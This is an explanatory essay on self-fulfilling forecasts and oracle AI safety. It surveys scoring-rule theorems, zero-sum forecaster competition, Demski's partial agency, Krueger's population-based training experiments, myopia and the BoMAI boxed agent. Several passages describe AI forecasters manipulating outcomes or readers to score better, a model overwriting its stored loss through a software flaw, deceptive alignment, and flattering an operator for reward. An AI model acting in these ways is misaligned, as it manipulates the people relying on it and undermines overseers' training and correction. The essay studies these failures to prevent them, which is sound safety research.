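If people will read forecasts anyway, perhaps a better scoring rule could make honest public forecasts the most rewarding ones. The theory of proper scoring rules normally assumes that forecasts do not influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who assumed that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event".

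Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) dropped the assumption for yes-or-no questions. In its model, strictly proper rules, under which only the honest report maximizes the expected score, could reward experts for manipulating the world, though a simple class of other rules avoided this. The model covered only particular kinds of influence. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) allowed the outcome to depend on the forecast in any way. If the forecaster announces p, the true probability becomes f(p), where f is a function that the forecaster knows and the person setting the rule does not.

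The terms "performatively optimal" and "performatively stable" come from Perdomo and colleagues. A forecast is performatively optimal if it earns the highest expected score when its effect on the world is included. It is performatively stable if no other forecast would earn a higher expected score were the outcome probabilities held at the values it produces. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, meaning the forecasts that match the probabilities they produce.

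For yes-or-no questions, a little calculus shows why the optimal forecast is usually something else. Let G(p) be the expected score for reporting p when the true probability is p. Under a smooth proper rule, someone who reports p when the true probability is q expects to score G(p) + G′(p)(q − p), the tangent formula that Armstrong used for his oracle. Put f(p) in place of q, and the expected score changes with the forecast at the rate

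G″(p) · (f(p) − p) + G′(p) · f′(p).

The left-hand term pulls the forecast towards the truth, and the right-hand term is the gain from changing the world. At a fixed point the left-hand term is zero but the right-hand term generally isn't, so the forecaster can raise its score by moving away from the honest answer.

Suppose the probability of a bank run is 0.2 + 0.5p after a forecast of p. Under squared error, the expected penalty is then 0.2 + 0.1p. This is lowest at p = 0, so the forecaster should announce that a run is impossible, although the true probability of a run is then 0.2. The honest forecast of 0.4 has a higher expected penalty of 0.24. This lie happens to calm the depositors. But if they were slightly more nervous, with a reaction of 0.3 + 0.5p, the honest forecast would be 0.6 and the expected penalty would be 0.3 − 0.1p. The forecaster should then announce that a run is certain,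 which raises its probability to 0.8. The expected penalty for the best forecast is 0.2 in both cases, because a run with probability 0.8 is as predictable as one with probability 0.2 and the scoring rule does not count the harm.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved general versions of this. In their theorems, L is the Lipschitz constant of f, the most that f's output can change per unit change in the forecast (0.5 for the bank).

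- For any strictly proper scoring rule, and any forecast that gives every outcome a positive probability, there is an f with L < 1 for which that forecast is the only fixed point and yet some other forecast scores higher.
- Suppose the scoring rule is twice differentiable and f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution. Then, with probability 1, no forecast that gives every outcome a positive probability is both optimal and a fixed point.
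- For two outcomes, and for any L and any ε > 0, there is a scoring rule under which every optimal forecast is within ε of the true probabilities, whatever f with that L describes the world.
- For three outcomes and any L > 0, no proper scoring rule can guarantee even one optimal forecast within ε of the truth for every such f, once ε is small enough. When L is small, the best possible guarantee allows an error at least proportional to L.

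They also bounded the error. For a yes-or-no question, with f and the scoring rule smooth and G″(p) positive, an optimal forecast p satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| · |G′(p)| / G″(p).

If L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and replacing |f′(p)| with L in this bound, then dividing by 1 − L, gives an upper bound on its distance from p. For the bank, the upper bounds are 0.25 and 0.5, and the actual distances are 0.2 and 0.4.

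The error bound also shows how the positive result for two outcomes works. If G(p) = e^(Kp), then G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere, so increasing K makes the error arbitrarily small. But increasing K also makes the stakes very uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues remarked that a human expert might have to earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2, and that a model trained this way might forecast badly where the stakes are low.

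They proved that every scoring rule with such a guarantee has this defect. Their formula compares the penalty for a small misreport at different true probabilities. For L = 1 and true probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 requires the largest penalty to be at least 7 times the smallest. For an error below 0.001, the ratio must be more than 10²⁰.

Even if a scoring rule made all forecasts honest, the forecaster would still prefer some fixed points to others. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point that is a weighted average of other fixed points scores worse than at least one of them. For yes-or-no questions, the best-scoring fixed point is therefore always the one with the lowest or highest probability, which is why the startup oracle avoids 0.8.

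To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes, where the true probabilities depended linearly on the forecast. Under a squared-error rule, the optimal forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point, measured as straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. The simulations describe ideal forecasters that maximise their expected score, so they are not evidence that trained models behave this way.

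Another way to get honest forecasts is to change the procedure that finds them. The forecaster announces a forecast, works out the probabilities that result, chooses the best forecast for those probabilities as if they were fixed, and repeats the process with the new forecast. Starting from 0.3, the bank's forecasts would be 0.35, 0.375 and 0.3875, approaching 0.4. The procedure always converges if L is below 1, and no step rewards a forecast for changing the world. If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast affects which one the procedure reaches.

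### Making forecasters compete

A forecast of a bank run affects the bank only through what people do after reading it. One could instead ask for a forecast under each possible action, such as the central bank guaranteeing deposits or not guaranteeing them. Each of these forecasts already specifies people's response, so it has no other way to change the outcome. But Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that the forecaster can still influence which action people take.

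An example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm (2010) has two actions, one with a 0.5 chance of success and the other with 0.25. The decision-maker takes whichever has the better forecast, and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happens. Honest forecasts lead to the first action and an expected score of −0.69. If the forecaster claims that the first action has only a 0.2 chance, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The forecaster gains by steering people to the worse action because its outcome is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that with one forecaster, and a decision-maker who always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule prevents this. (A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to write human preferences into it.)

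Hudson found that competition between two forecasters can reward honesty where scoring a single forecaster does not. Each receives its own score minus the other's, which makes the competition zero-sum. Suppose the better action has a 0.5 chance of success, but both forecasters claim 0.2. Their scores are equal, so each nets zero. If one switches to the honest 0.5, and the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action, the better action goes ahead. The honest forecaster then expects to score −0.69 and the other −0.92, so the honest one nets 0.22 and the other loses the same amount. Steering the decision-maker to a more predictable action gives neither forecaster an advantage, because it raises both scores equally.

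Hudson's main theorem covers two or more forecasters with zero-sum scores and a decision-maker who judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the one that looks best. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster could improve its score by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and every forecaster reports its true probabilities for that action. Honesty about all the actions is always an equilibrium, but in other equilibria forecasters may misreport the untaken actions, because doing so doesn't lower their scores. Hudson also proved a converse, that any symmetric scoring rule that achieves the theorem's result must be zero-sum, whichever symmetric decision rule is used with it. Honesty of this kind is therefore unlikely to arise by accident in ordinary training.

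The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor choosing lunch lists the nearby restaurants but not the dishes, so a forecast that she will not enjoy a restaurant could still lead her to order something cheap there. A detailed list can be very long, but she can search it by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes about log₂ N comparisons for N actions.

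Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the networks gain from influencing a simulated user's choice. With ordinary scoring, they became very accurate about the actions the user took but less accurate about actions in general, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that networks had already learned. When the competing predictions came from two slightly different versions of the same network, zero-sum training worked faster than removing the incentive to influence the user. These results support the theory under conditions close to its assumptions, but Hudson acknowledged that the method still needed testing in more complex environments and on real data.

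### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer, because anyone who reads the answer knows that it describes a situation they are not in. For the bank, the counterfactual answer is 0.3, and publishing it makes the true probability 0.35. The objection matters less to people who want a warning about a disaster they intend to prevent, which is the use Holtman had in mind, and more to the founder, who wants to know what will happen once her investors have read the forecast.

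But when a forecast accounts for its own effect on readers, there may be several fixed points, meaning predictions that would each be accurate if published. Any way of choosing among them gives the oracle some discretion. Heitzig accepts that oracles influence people, since people consult them for that purpose. To remove the choice, he proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a rule specified in advance.

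The set has to remain correct after people read it. Requiring only that announcing a set C leads to a probability inside C does not determine which set to announce. In the startup example, the set containing only 0.1 meets this requirement, and so does the set containing only 0.9. These two sets don't overlap, so no set that meets the requirement is contained in all the others, and the oracle would again have to choose. The range from 0 to 1 also meets the requirement but gives the founder no information.

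Heitzig therefore imposes a stricter condition. Let f(C) now stand for the probability that results from announcing the set C. A reader might narrow the set down and act on part of it, so he requires

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Narrowing C to any of its subsets must lead to a probability in C, and every probability in C must result from narrowing C to some subset. The empty set counts as a subset and stands for the oracle giving no answer, so C always includes the baseline probability. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about ordered collections such as the subsets of a set, guarantees that a smallest such C exists, and Heitzig's oracle reports it.

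The smallest set can consist of scattered pieces, so Heitzig also considers a version that allows only intervals. He proves that the answer is then the interval between the baseline and the fixed point reached by starting at the baseline and repeatedly applying the reaction. This holds if the reaction to a single number is continuous and never falls as the number rises, and if the reaction to a set lies between the lowest and highest reactions to the individual numbers in it.

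The bank's reaction to a single number, 0.2 + 0.5p, is continuous and increasing. Both conditions hold if we add an assumption about the reaction to sets, for example that depositors react to the midpoint of an interval as they would to a single number. From the baseline of 0.3 the sequence is again 0.35, 0.375 and so on, approaching 0.4, so the oracle reports the interval from 0.3 to 0.4. If depositors react to its midpoint of 0.35, the probability of a run becomes 0.375, which is inside the interval. However they narrow it down, the result lies between 0.35 and 0.4. The interval extends below 0.35 only because it must include what would happen without an answer, so the report is vaguer than it needs to be for someone who has read it.

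The startup example shows a larger drawback. Heitzig sets its baseline at 0.4, and the sequence falls from there towards 0.1. If the founder's reactions met his conditions, the interval would run from 0.1 to 0.4 and leave out both optimistic fixed points. He assumes instead that ambiguity unsettles her and pulls the outcome back towards the baseline, which breaks the condition on sets. If the set need not be an interval, the smallest one is then a continuous range from 0.10 to about 0.26, with isolated points above it. He also offers a variant that must include every single-number fixed point, which gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90. This range favours none of the three fixed points, but it gives the founder little information. The designers would have to choose between the versions beforehand, so they keep some discretion.

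The proposal's main assumption is that the oracle can estimate how people would react to every possible answer, including sets it will never announce and the case where it gives no answer. Errors in those estimates move the ends of the interval. If the oracle estimated that the bank's depositors would react by 0.2 + 0.6p, it would report a range from 0.3 to 0.5. Heitzig proposes that a predictor estimate the reactions and a separate search procedure compute the set, with no training signal passing from the choice of set back to the predictor. He suggests this as a tie-breaking rule for Scientist AI, whose designers have their own treatment of fixed points. Only the answer the oracle gives is followed by an outcome that people can check, and he lists as an open question how a predictor should learn the reactions to all the others.

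## Partial agency: which effects does training reward?

A forecaster can lower its error by describing the world better or by changing the world to fit its description. Erasures, special scoring rules and set-valued answers are attempts to stop it from changing the world to improve its score. The alignment researcher Abram Demski started instead from the observation that people change their beliefs when those beliefs disagree with reality, and that most machine-learning systems that make predictions seem to work the same way. In *Partial Agency* (2019), the first post of a six-part sequence with the same title, he asked why training so often rewards only better descriptions, and whether it always will.

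In Demski's terms, a partial agent ignores some of the routes by which its output affects the result, while a full agent uses all of them. Armstrong's rule, under which a system ignores its influence over its own stop button, was an attempt at partial agency. Demski had long assumed that attempts to build in such limits would fail, since a capable agent gains by using more routes. He became less sure when he considered accurate belief, because even a full agent seems to need some internal process that adjusts its beliefs to match the world and never tries to make them true by changing the world.

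### The accuracy term and the influence term

A little calculus separates the two ways of lowering the error. Suppose a website forecasts the probability x that a concert will sell out, and fans who see a high forecast hurry to buy tickets. Call the resulting probability q(x). With squared error as the loss (the number that training tries to reduce), the expected loss is

L(x) = q(x)(1 − x)² + (1 − q(x))x² = x² − 2x·q(x) + q(x).

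Its derivative, the rate at which the expected loss changes as the forecast rises, is

L′(x) = 2(x − q) + q′(1 − 2x),

where q′ is the rate at which raising the forecast raises the probability. This is the squared-error case of the formula that Oesterheld and colleagues studied, with the sign reversed because a loss is a penalty.

As before, one term, 2(x − q), rewards accuracy and the other, q′(1 − 2x), rewards influence. A negative derivative pushes the forecast up.

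Let q(x) = 0.4 + 0.5x. The honest forecast is 0.8, because 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. At that forecast, the accuracy term is zero and the influence term is 0.5 × (1 − 1.6) = −0.30, which pushes the forecast above the honest value. As with the more nervous bank depositors, the push continues as the forecast rises. The expected loss simplifies to 0.4 − 0.3x, so the forecast climbs to 1, although the concert then sells out with a probability of only 0.9.

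A stop-gradient treats q as a fixed number when computing the derivative, even though the forecast affects q. This removes the influence term and leaves 2(x − q), which here equals x − 0.8, so training settles at 0.8 from any starting point. The forecast still sends fans to the box office, but training no longer raises or lowers the forecast because of this effect.

Ordinary training on recorded outcomes has the same effect without an added instruction. The record contains only y, which is 1 if the concert sold out and 0 if it didn't, and the derivative of (x − y)² with y held fixed is 2(x − y). On average that is 2(x − q), which is the accuracy term alone, with nothing to represent the fans.

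Learning by trial and error gives a different result. Suppose the website publishes 0.7 for some concerts and 0.9 for others, then keeps whichever forecast had the lower average loss. The true probabilities turn out to be 0.75 and 0.85, so both forecasts are wrong by 0.05. But their expected losses are 0.19 and 0.13, so the website keeps 0.9. Since the errors are equal, the whole difference in loss is a reward for influence. Both training methods use the same loss function, so we cannot predict from the loss function alone whether a forecaster will learn to use its influence. We also have to know how the training method uses losses to change the forecaster.

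Demski credited the term "stop-gradient" to a colleague and compared the idea with a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others' strategies, taken as fixed. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Suppose a driver who swerves alone loses 1 point to the other, a crash costs each of them 10, and nothing happens if both swerve. In one equilibrium, each driver goes straight 10% of the time and loses 0.1 points on average. If the opponent knows a driver's habits and reacts to them, the driver can do better by going straight 20% of the time. The opponent's best reply is then always to swerve, and the driver gains 0.2 points on average. The equilibrium calculation ignores the effect of a driver's habits on the opponent's reply, much as a stop-gradient ignores the effect of the forecast on the fans.

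*The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), a later post that Demski himself labelled "slightly crazy", discusses why this treatment suits prediction but not action. An outcome shows a forecaster which forecast was wrong and in which direction to correct it. A reward doesn't show a system learning to act which of its earlier actions earned it, or what the alternatives would have earned. Some methods credit every action that came before a reward. This works on average, but the learning is noisy, and Demski thought it depended on returning to similar situations repeatedly. The usual solution is to learn to predict how good each situation is, then use those predictions to judge actions. Demski disliked the conclusion that a learning agent needs a predictive part protected from its practical aims. For someone who only wants an oracle, the same conclusion is encouraging, because it suggests that the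 predictive part can learn without the part that acts.

### Who gets the credit for an easier question?

The concert forecast influences the event it describes. An answer can also influence later questions. Bostrom worried, for example, that an oracle might calm a market to make next month's price easier to forecast. Demski thought ordinary supervised learning would usually discourage this too.

Suppose a network could give a slightly worse answer today that made tomorrow's question much easier. Tomorrow's low loss strengthens the parts of the network that produced tomorrow's answer. It gives no extra credit to the parts that made the question easy, which incurred a slightly higher loss today. Other parts, which Demski called parasites, can answer the easy question just as well without having incurred that loss. Training strengthens the parasites at the expense of the manipulative parts,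 so the manipulation dies out.

He offered this as a rough intuition and asked whether anyone could make it formal. He also pointed out a gap in it. If the same parts of the network both make the question easy and exploit that, they do get the credit. An inner optimizer, a goal-directed process that arises inside the trained network, could be such a case, because all the corrections would pass through one coherent structure that outsiders cannot easily imitate.

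Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, proposed a simpler explanation in the comments. Learning algorithms treat their training examples as independent draws from the same source. An algorithm that assumes this cannot represent the effect of one answer on the next question, so it cannot reward that effect. Demski at first agreed, then decided that independence was not the real explanation. His counterexample was Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis about a sequence without assuming independence. Suppose the leading hypothesis skews its predictions to make the future easier to predict. A minor hypothesis that forecasts the easier future equally well, without the skewed predictions, scores better and gains weight. Eventually the manipulative hypothesis has too little weight to influence anything. Shah replied that he had only meant independence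 as a particularly clean example.

If training examples really are independent, no answer can make a later question easier. But "independent examples" can also mean only that the algorithm assumes independence. In that case, an answer may be able to make later questions much easier, and safety depends on the algorithm continuing to fail to detect this. Even when examples really are independent, an answer can influence the outcome of its own question. For example, a thousand concerts may be unrelated, but a forecast of ticket sales for any one of them can still lead fans to buy tickets to it.

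Wei Dai raised an extreme version of that last problem. Training might produce a model whose goal is a low number in the part of the computer's memory that stores the loss. Such a model would answer well as long as good answers were the easiest way to get a low number. A capable enough version might instead output text that exploits a software flaw to overwrite the number, or to overwrite the correct answer that the model's output is compared with. Another commenter thought this unlikely because training tends to produce simpler goals that don't require a detailed model of the computer. Dai replied that the simpler goals would score worse if the data were varied enough. Demski suspected that Dai was wrong about what would probably happen, but accepted that a system that ignores later questions might still tamper with the present one.

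Shah was also pessimistic about using partial agency for safety. He expected most kinds of it to handicap a powerful system too much. He also expected that a model would work its way towards full agency if it could reason about its situation and was really trying to maximise something. Another objection was that training might find full agency more easily, because ignoring a route is mathematically strange. Demski answered that manipulation could appear early in training for this reason but still lose out in the long run if training penalised it. That helps only if training runs long enough and the system does no serious damage before then.

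### When the benefit stays private

The parasite argument depends on every competitor being able to benefit from manipulation. In the last post of the sequence, from February 2020, Demski described a learner in which not every competitor can. It holds many competing hypotheses and reweights them by Bayes' rule, in proportion to the probability each assigned to what happened. It also keeps a diagnostic log that the hypotheses can write to and people read.

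A hypothesis would gain nothing on its rivals by writing a message that made the world easier to predict, because the message would help many hypotheses at once. It would gain by writing a message that caused an event its rivals didn't expect. If it gave the event a probability of 0.9 and they gave it 0.01, its weight relative to theirs would rise ninetyfold when the event occurred. Bayes' rule would then favour hypotheses that made the world less predictable for the learner as a whole. Demski compared this to a gene that releases a toxic gas slightly less harmful to its carriers than to everyone else. Natural selection would favour the gene even as the population shrank. The log isn't essential to the example, since predictions that affect people's decisions could have the same effect.

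He had no experiment to support the argument, and he was unsure how far it applied to neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts one network rather than choosing among many competing ones. Applying the argument to neural networks depends on the idea that a large network contains many small subnetworks, and that training selects the ones that happened to start with good weights.

Demski had already put several of these worries into a story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a general-purpose prediction machine. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that such a machine would probably model itself as just another object in the world, and offered money for a convincing account of how it would go wrong. In response, Demski asked which kind of failure he meant, and distinguished among others:

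- giving up accuracy on one question to gain more on later ones;
- choosing, for a single question, the self-fulfilling prophecy with the lowest loss;
- making self-fulfilling prophecies without choosing them for their score;
- manipulating the world for some other purpose.

The parasite argument applies to doing worse on one question to do better on others, and a stop-gradient applies to choosing a prophecy for its score. Neither prevents all self-fulfilling prophecies. The stop-gradient forecast of 0.8 for the concert is still self-fulfilling, because the fans might have behaved quite differently without any forecast. They also don't remove a purpose that the system has picked up in some other way.

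Demski's example of an unplanned self-fulfilling prophecy involves a person who often does what a machine predicts, if they can see how. The machine starts with ordinary predictions, and the person follows some of them and becomes a little more regular. The machine learns the new pattern, and the person becomes more regular still. This process reaches a fixed point without a deliberate search for one. If the machine learns to anticipate the process, it can skip steps and do more of the search in its own computation.

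Most of the argument with John_Maxwell was about whether the machine would recognise itself. Evan Hubinger thought it would. He argued that if a network has to model itself, training should favour reusing the machinery that already makes its predictions, because that takes less complexity than storing a separate description of it. John_Maxwell replied that knowing how to make predictions is different from recognising oneself as the thing in the world that makes them. Lukas Finnveden focused on the training data instead. If the machine's predictions affect the outcomes used to train it, a model that happens to find fixed points will score well and training will select it. He thought this probably wouldn't happen if training used only data that the machine could not have affected and the model stayed frozen afterwards. Finnveden's condition is more useful because a designer can check it without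 knowing whether the network recognises itself.

### Krueger's experiments

Demski had conjectured that no learning system could reliably produce full agency, meaning that none would eventually learn to take every opportunity to improve some of its results without worsening others. A commenter called Ofer objected that evolutionary algorithms might be a counterexample. These keep a population of models, score each one and copy the best, so a model that made later questions easier should score well later and spread. Demski pointed out that if all the models face the same later questions, all of them benefit. Ofer agreed and withdrew the argument in November 2019, though the conjecture remained unproved.

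But Demski's reply fails if each model has a separate environment, because each model then receives the benefits it produces. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested a method of this kind. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a system changing the data it will later face. They call an incentive to do so "hidden" if it exists but the learner behaves as though it didn't, and "revealed" if the learner would learn to follow it given enough capacity and training. In the concert example, the incentive is hidden when the model trains on recorded outcomes and revealed when it trains by trial and error.

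The experiments used population-based training, which has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, many learners train in parallel by ordinary methods. After a set number of steps, the outer loop replaces the worst-scoring 20% of learners with copies of learners from the best 20%, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. This is a form of meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another. Engineers use it to get better results, without intending to change the system's goal.

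The researchers built two very small environments as tests. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the correct prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one particular number, the other is certain to be zero on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the other number perfectly predictable next time. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes such predictions.

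The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The inner loop counts only the current reward, so it should learn to defect. Cooperation here is a failure, because it means the learner is giving up present reward to improve its own future situation.

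The learners almost never failed either test without the outer loop but often did with it, especially when the population was large (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and the outer loop acted frequently. The loss and the reward were the same in both cases. The outer loop compared learners after their earlier choices had taken effect and copied those whose choices had left them in a good position.

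The failures persisted even when the outer loop acted after every step and scored only that step. Krueger and colleagues suggested that this happens because a learner's current and past choices are correlated. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so it tends to score 0, while a habitual defector tends to score −0.5. Selection on a single round therefore favours cooperators, even though later rewards don't count. To separate this effect from the maximisation of reward over several steps, they replaced the outer loop with one that only maximised total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared for intervals longer than one step, but not for intervals of one step.

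To test correlation alone, the researchers used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with no outer loop and no weight on future reward. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. The estimated values of cooperating and defecting both stayed near −0.07 in these runs, and cooperation also persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. However, the researchers had to start the learner in the cooperative state with an artificial memory of having defected and scored −0.5. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting the weight on future reward to zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how often this method fails in practice.

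These results are relevant to oracles even if nobody trains one with population-based training. A company might give several versions of an oracle to separate groups of customers for a month and keep the version with the fewest errors. It would be running an outer loop by hand, and a version that had made its own customers more predictable would have an advantage. The results may not fully carry over to other methods, however, because population-based training can select manipulative behaviour more directly than many other forms of meta-learning. It copies the learned weights of the successful networks, whereas those methods only tune the settings.

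### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping. They ran several copies of the environment and moved the learners between them, at every step if necessary. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next. In effect, the designers deliberately introduce the parasites from Demski's argument. Because the manipulative learner takes the loss and a rival gets the gain, manipulation no longer makes the outer loop more likely to copy a learner.

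Context swapping brought the failures in both small tests down to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except with a population of 10 and an outer loop acting at every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning experiment, no run with context swapping produced mainly cooperative behaviour.

A simple model of a news site had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a user would click, and the site put that article at the top of the page. Seeing an article on a topic increased that type of user's interest in the topic. Users also came back more often if they liked the article at the top. The network could therefore become more accurate by learning what its users wanted, by making their interests more uniform or by keeping the users who were easiest to predict.

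Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training raised accuracy faster. It also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and moved their interests further overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the site.

A faster learner might change its users more just because it is better at its job, so the researchers compared learners at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training above about 60% accuracy, but less below it. This supports their view that the outer loop rewarded influence, at least among learners good enough to exploit it. But the researchers had written the simulated site's rules so that its users would change under any training method, and the result held only when the mix of users started out roughly even and changed faster than individual interests did. None of the experiments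 used a language model or a learner that could plan a manipulation, so they don't show how readily a large model would learn to exploit the same incentive.

Context swapping failed on the news site. With ordinary training it mainly hampered learning, and with population-based training it made no significant difference to how much the users changed. Krueger and colleagues thought the method unsuited to this environment. The copies of the site began with identical users, but the users changed differently in each copy, so a learner moved from one copy to another made wrong predictions about its new users. Real groups of customers differ from the start, so a company that rotated versions of an oracle among them would probably have the same problem.

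## Myopic training and myopic decision rules

Armstrong's oracle is safe only if it gives no weight to reward after its episode ends, and Krueger's experiments showed that a training method can unintentionally break this condition. Researchers call the condition myopia, but they use the word for both a way of training a system and a rule the system uses to make decisions.

Myopic training rewards each answer or action only for its immediate result and gives future reward zero weight, so later events cannot reinforce it. A myopic model is a trained system that optimizes only for the present answer or episode when it makes a choice.

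Suppose a company trains a network to translate contracts and corrects it after each one, looking only at that translation. This training is myopic, but the network it produces may not be. The network might aim only to translate the current contract well, or it might have picked up a longer-term aim, such as staying in use, and translate well to avoid being replaced. It would earn the same scores in either case. Conversely, Evan Hubinger thought that training which counts later rewards could well produce a myopic model.

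### Why a myopic model would have no reason to deceive

Hubinger (2019), in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, described a myopic agent as one that tries to give the best answer to the current question and ignores long-term consequences. He wanted myopia because it seemed to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so it can do something else afterwards.

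Deceptive alignment would begin with an inner optimizer whose goal differs from the one its trainers intended. If it pursues that goal openly, training will correct it. An optimizer that understands this does better by giving the trainers the answers they want until they deploy it. This plan gives up something now for more later, so a model that places no value on later episodes has no reason to follow it.

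An honest model and a deceptive one look the same in training, and no behavioural test can cover every possible input. Hubinger therefore looked for a property that overseers could find by inspecting a model's internals. He pictured myopia as a stop-gradient within the model's planning. Like Demski, he took the way agents form accurate beliefs as a sign that such limits were fairly common.

He thought safety required more than myopia. The model would also need a task that is safe to do well, such as imitating a person who can consult the model. Adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, would have to remove other wrong goals. He also thought a myopic model might search for a good procedure to carry out its task and settle on one that was not myopic, so its goal would have to include making whatever it produced myopic too.

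Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied that myopia had "the wrong shape". He thought models deceive to gain power, so it would be easier to penalise a model for becoming more able to achieve its objective. Hubinger answered that myopia helps with imitation. If a model had to match a person consulting it and its objective included later episodes, it could give the person blank answers to make them easier to predict. A myopic model would just try to match the person as they are.

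Abram Demski objected that a system that cares only about the next second would still use up all the world's resources in the first half-second if that helped in the remaining half. The designers have to choose a horizon too short for any such plan, and Demski asked how short that was. Any definition of myopia based on time has this problem, because it makes safety depend on how fast the system can act.

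### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI ("boxed myopic AI"), an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it tasks and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent tries to maximise only the reward within the current episode. It could change the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, when there is no more reward to earn. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions and the agent learns from the results.

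They proved that, as the number of episodes grows without limit, the agent reaches human-level intelligence, in the sense that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. With a probability that the designers can bring as close to 1 as they like, it also becomes "unambitious", meaning that it does not seek arbitrary power in the world. They contrasted this with AIXI, Hutter's earlier mathematical model of an ideal reward maximiser, which would eventually seek power to control its own reward.

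The agent has to learn that nothing after the door opens affects its reward, which is difficult. Suppose it considers two explanations of its past, one in which the reward is the number the operator types and another in which it is the number that will be in the computer's records next year. If nobody has ever altered the records, both explanations fit every past episode, but an agent that believes the second has a reason to influence whoever looks after the records. The proof deals with this by giving less initial weight to explanations that need more memory to compute. It assumes that the true explanation is among those the agent considers, and that an explanation which also has to keep track of the outside world needs more memory than one that covers only what happens before the door opens. This is a plausible assumption about the world, but the theorem fails without it.

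The guarantee also applies only in the limit. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues offered what they called informal claims. They expected that, well before the agent could plan competently about the outside world, it would learn that opening the door ends its reward, and they thought the mentor's episodes could teach it this. They compared the algorithm to minimax, which plays a game by working out every line of play to the end. Minimax is impractical, but it guided the design of practical programs. Their revised version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), reaches the same conclusions with the same limits.

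Unlike the counterfactual oracle, BoMAI can still earn reward after a person reads its output. The door removes its incentive to change the outside world, but not its incentive to flatter or mislead the operator into giving a high score before the episode ends.

### Approval in place of results

A system that optimizes only for immediate reward is not much use for long projects unless the reward reflects later consequences. Paul Christiano and others therefore proposed that an overseer reward each action according to how good an idea it seems at the time. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that training on the overseer's approval would make systems much weaker and that nobody had shown it would make them safer.

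The loss of strength comes from making the overseer, rather than the system, predict what actions will lead to. The people who trained AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, only needed to recognise a won game, and the program worked out which moves had led there. To approve each move in advance, they would have had to understand its merits. Ngo thought this would have set the project back by years or decades. Similarly, someone can judge a speech better from the audience's reaction than from the draft.

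His argument about safety started from an equivalence. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. For any such M, Ngo defined an ordinary reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation, γ is the weight on future reward, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. A far-sighted system that maximises its total reward under R chooses the same actions as a myopic one that maximises M at every step.

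For example, an assistant can do research before writing a report or skip it. The best report would earn 8 points after research and 5 without it. The overseer deducts 1 point for the research, so it gives 7 points of approval for researching and 5 for skipping. With γ = 1, the formula gives a reward of 7 − 8 = −1 for researching and 5 − 5 = 0 for skipping. A far-sighted assistant adds the points for the report, gets −1 + 8 = 7 for researching and 0 + 5 = 5 for skipping, and does the research. A myopic assistant compares only the approvals, 7 and 5, and also does the research. But to predict those approvals, it may have to work out how the report will turn out. Ngo concluded that myopic training can reward the same long-range planning as ordinary training, and so need not produce a myopic model.

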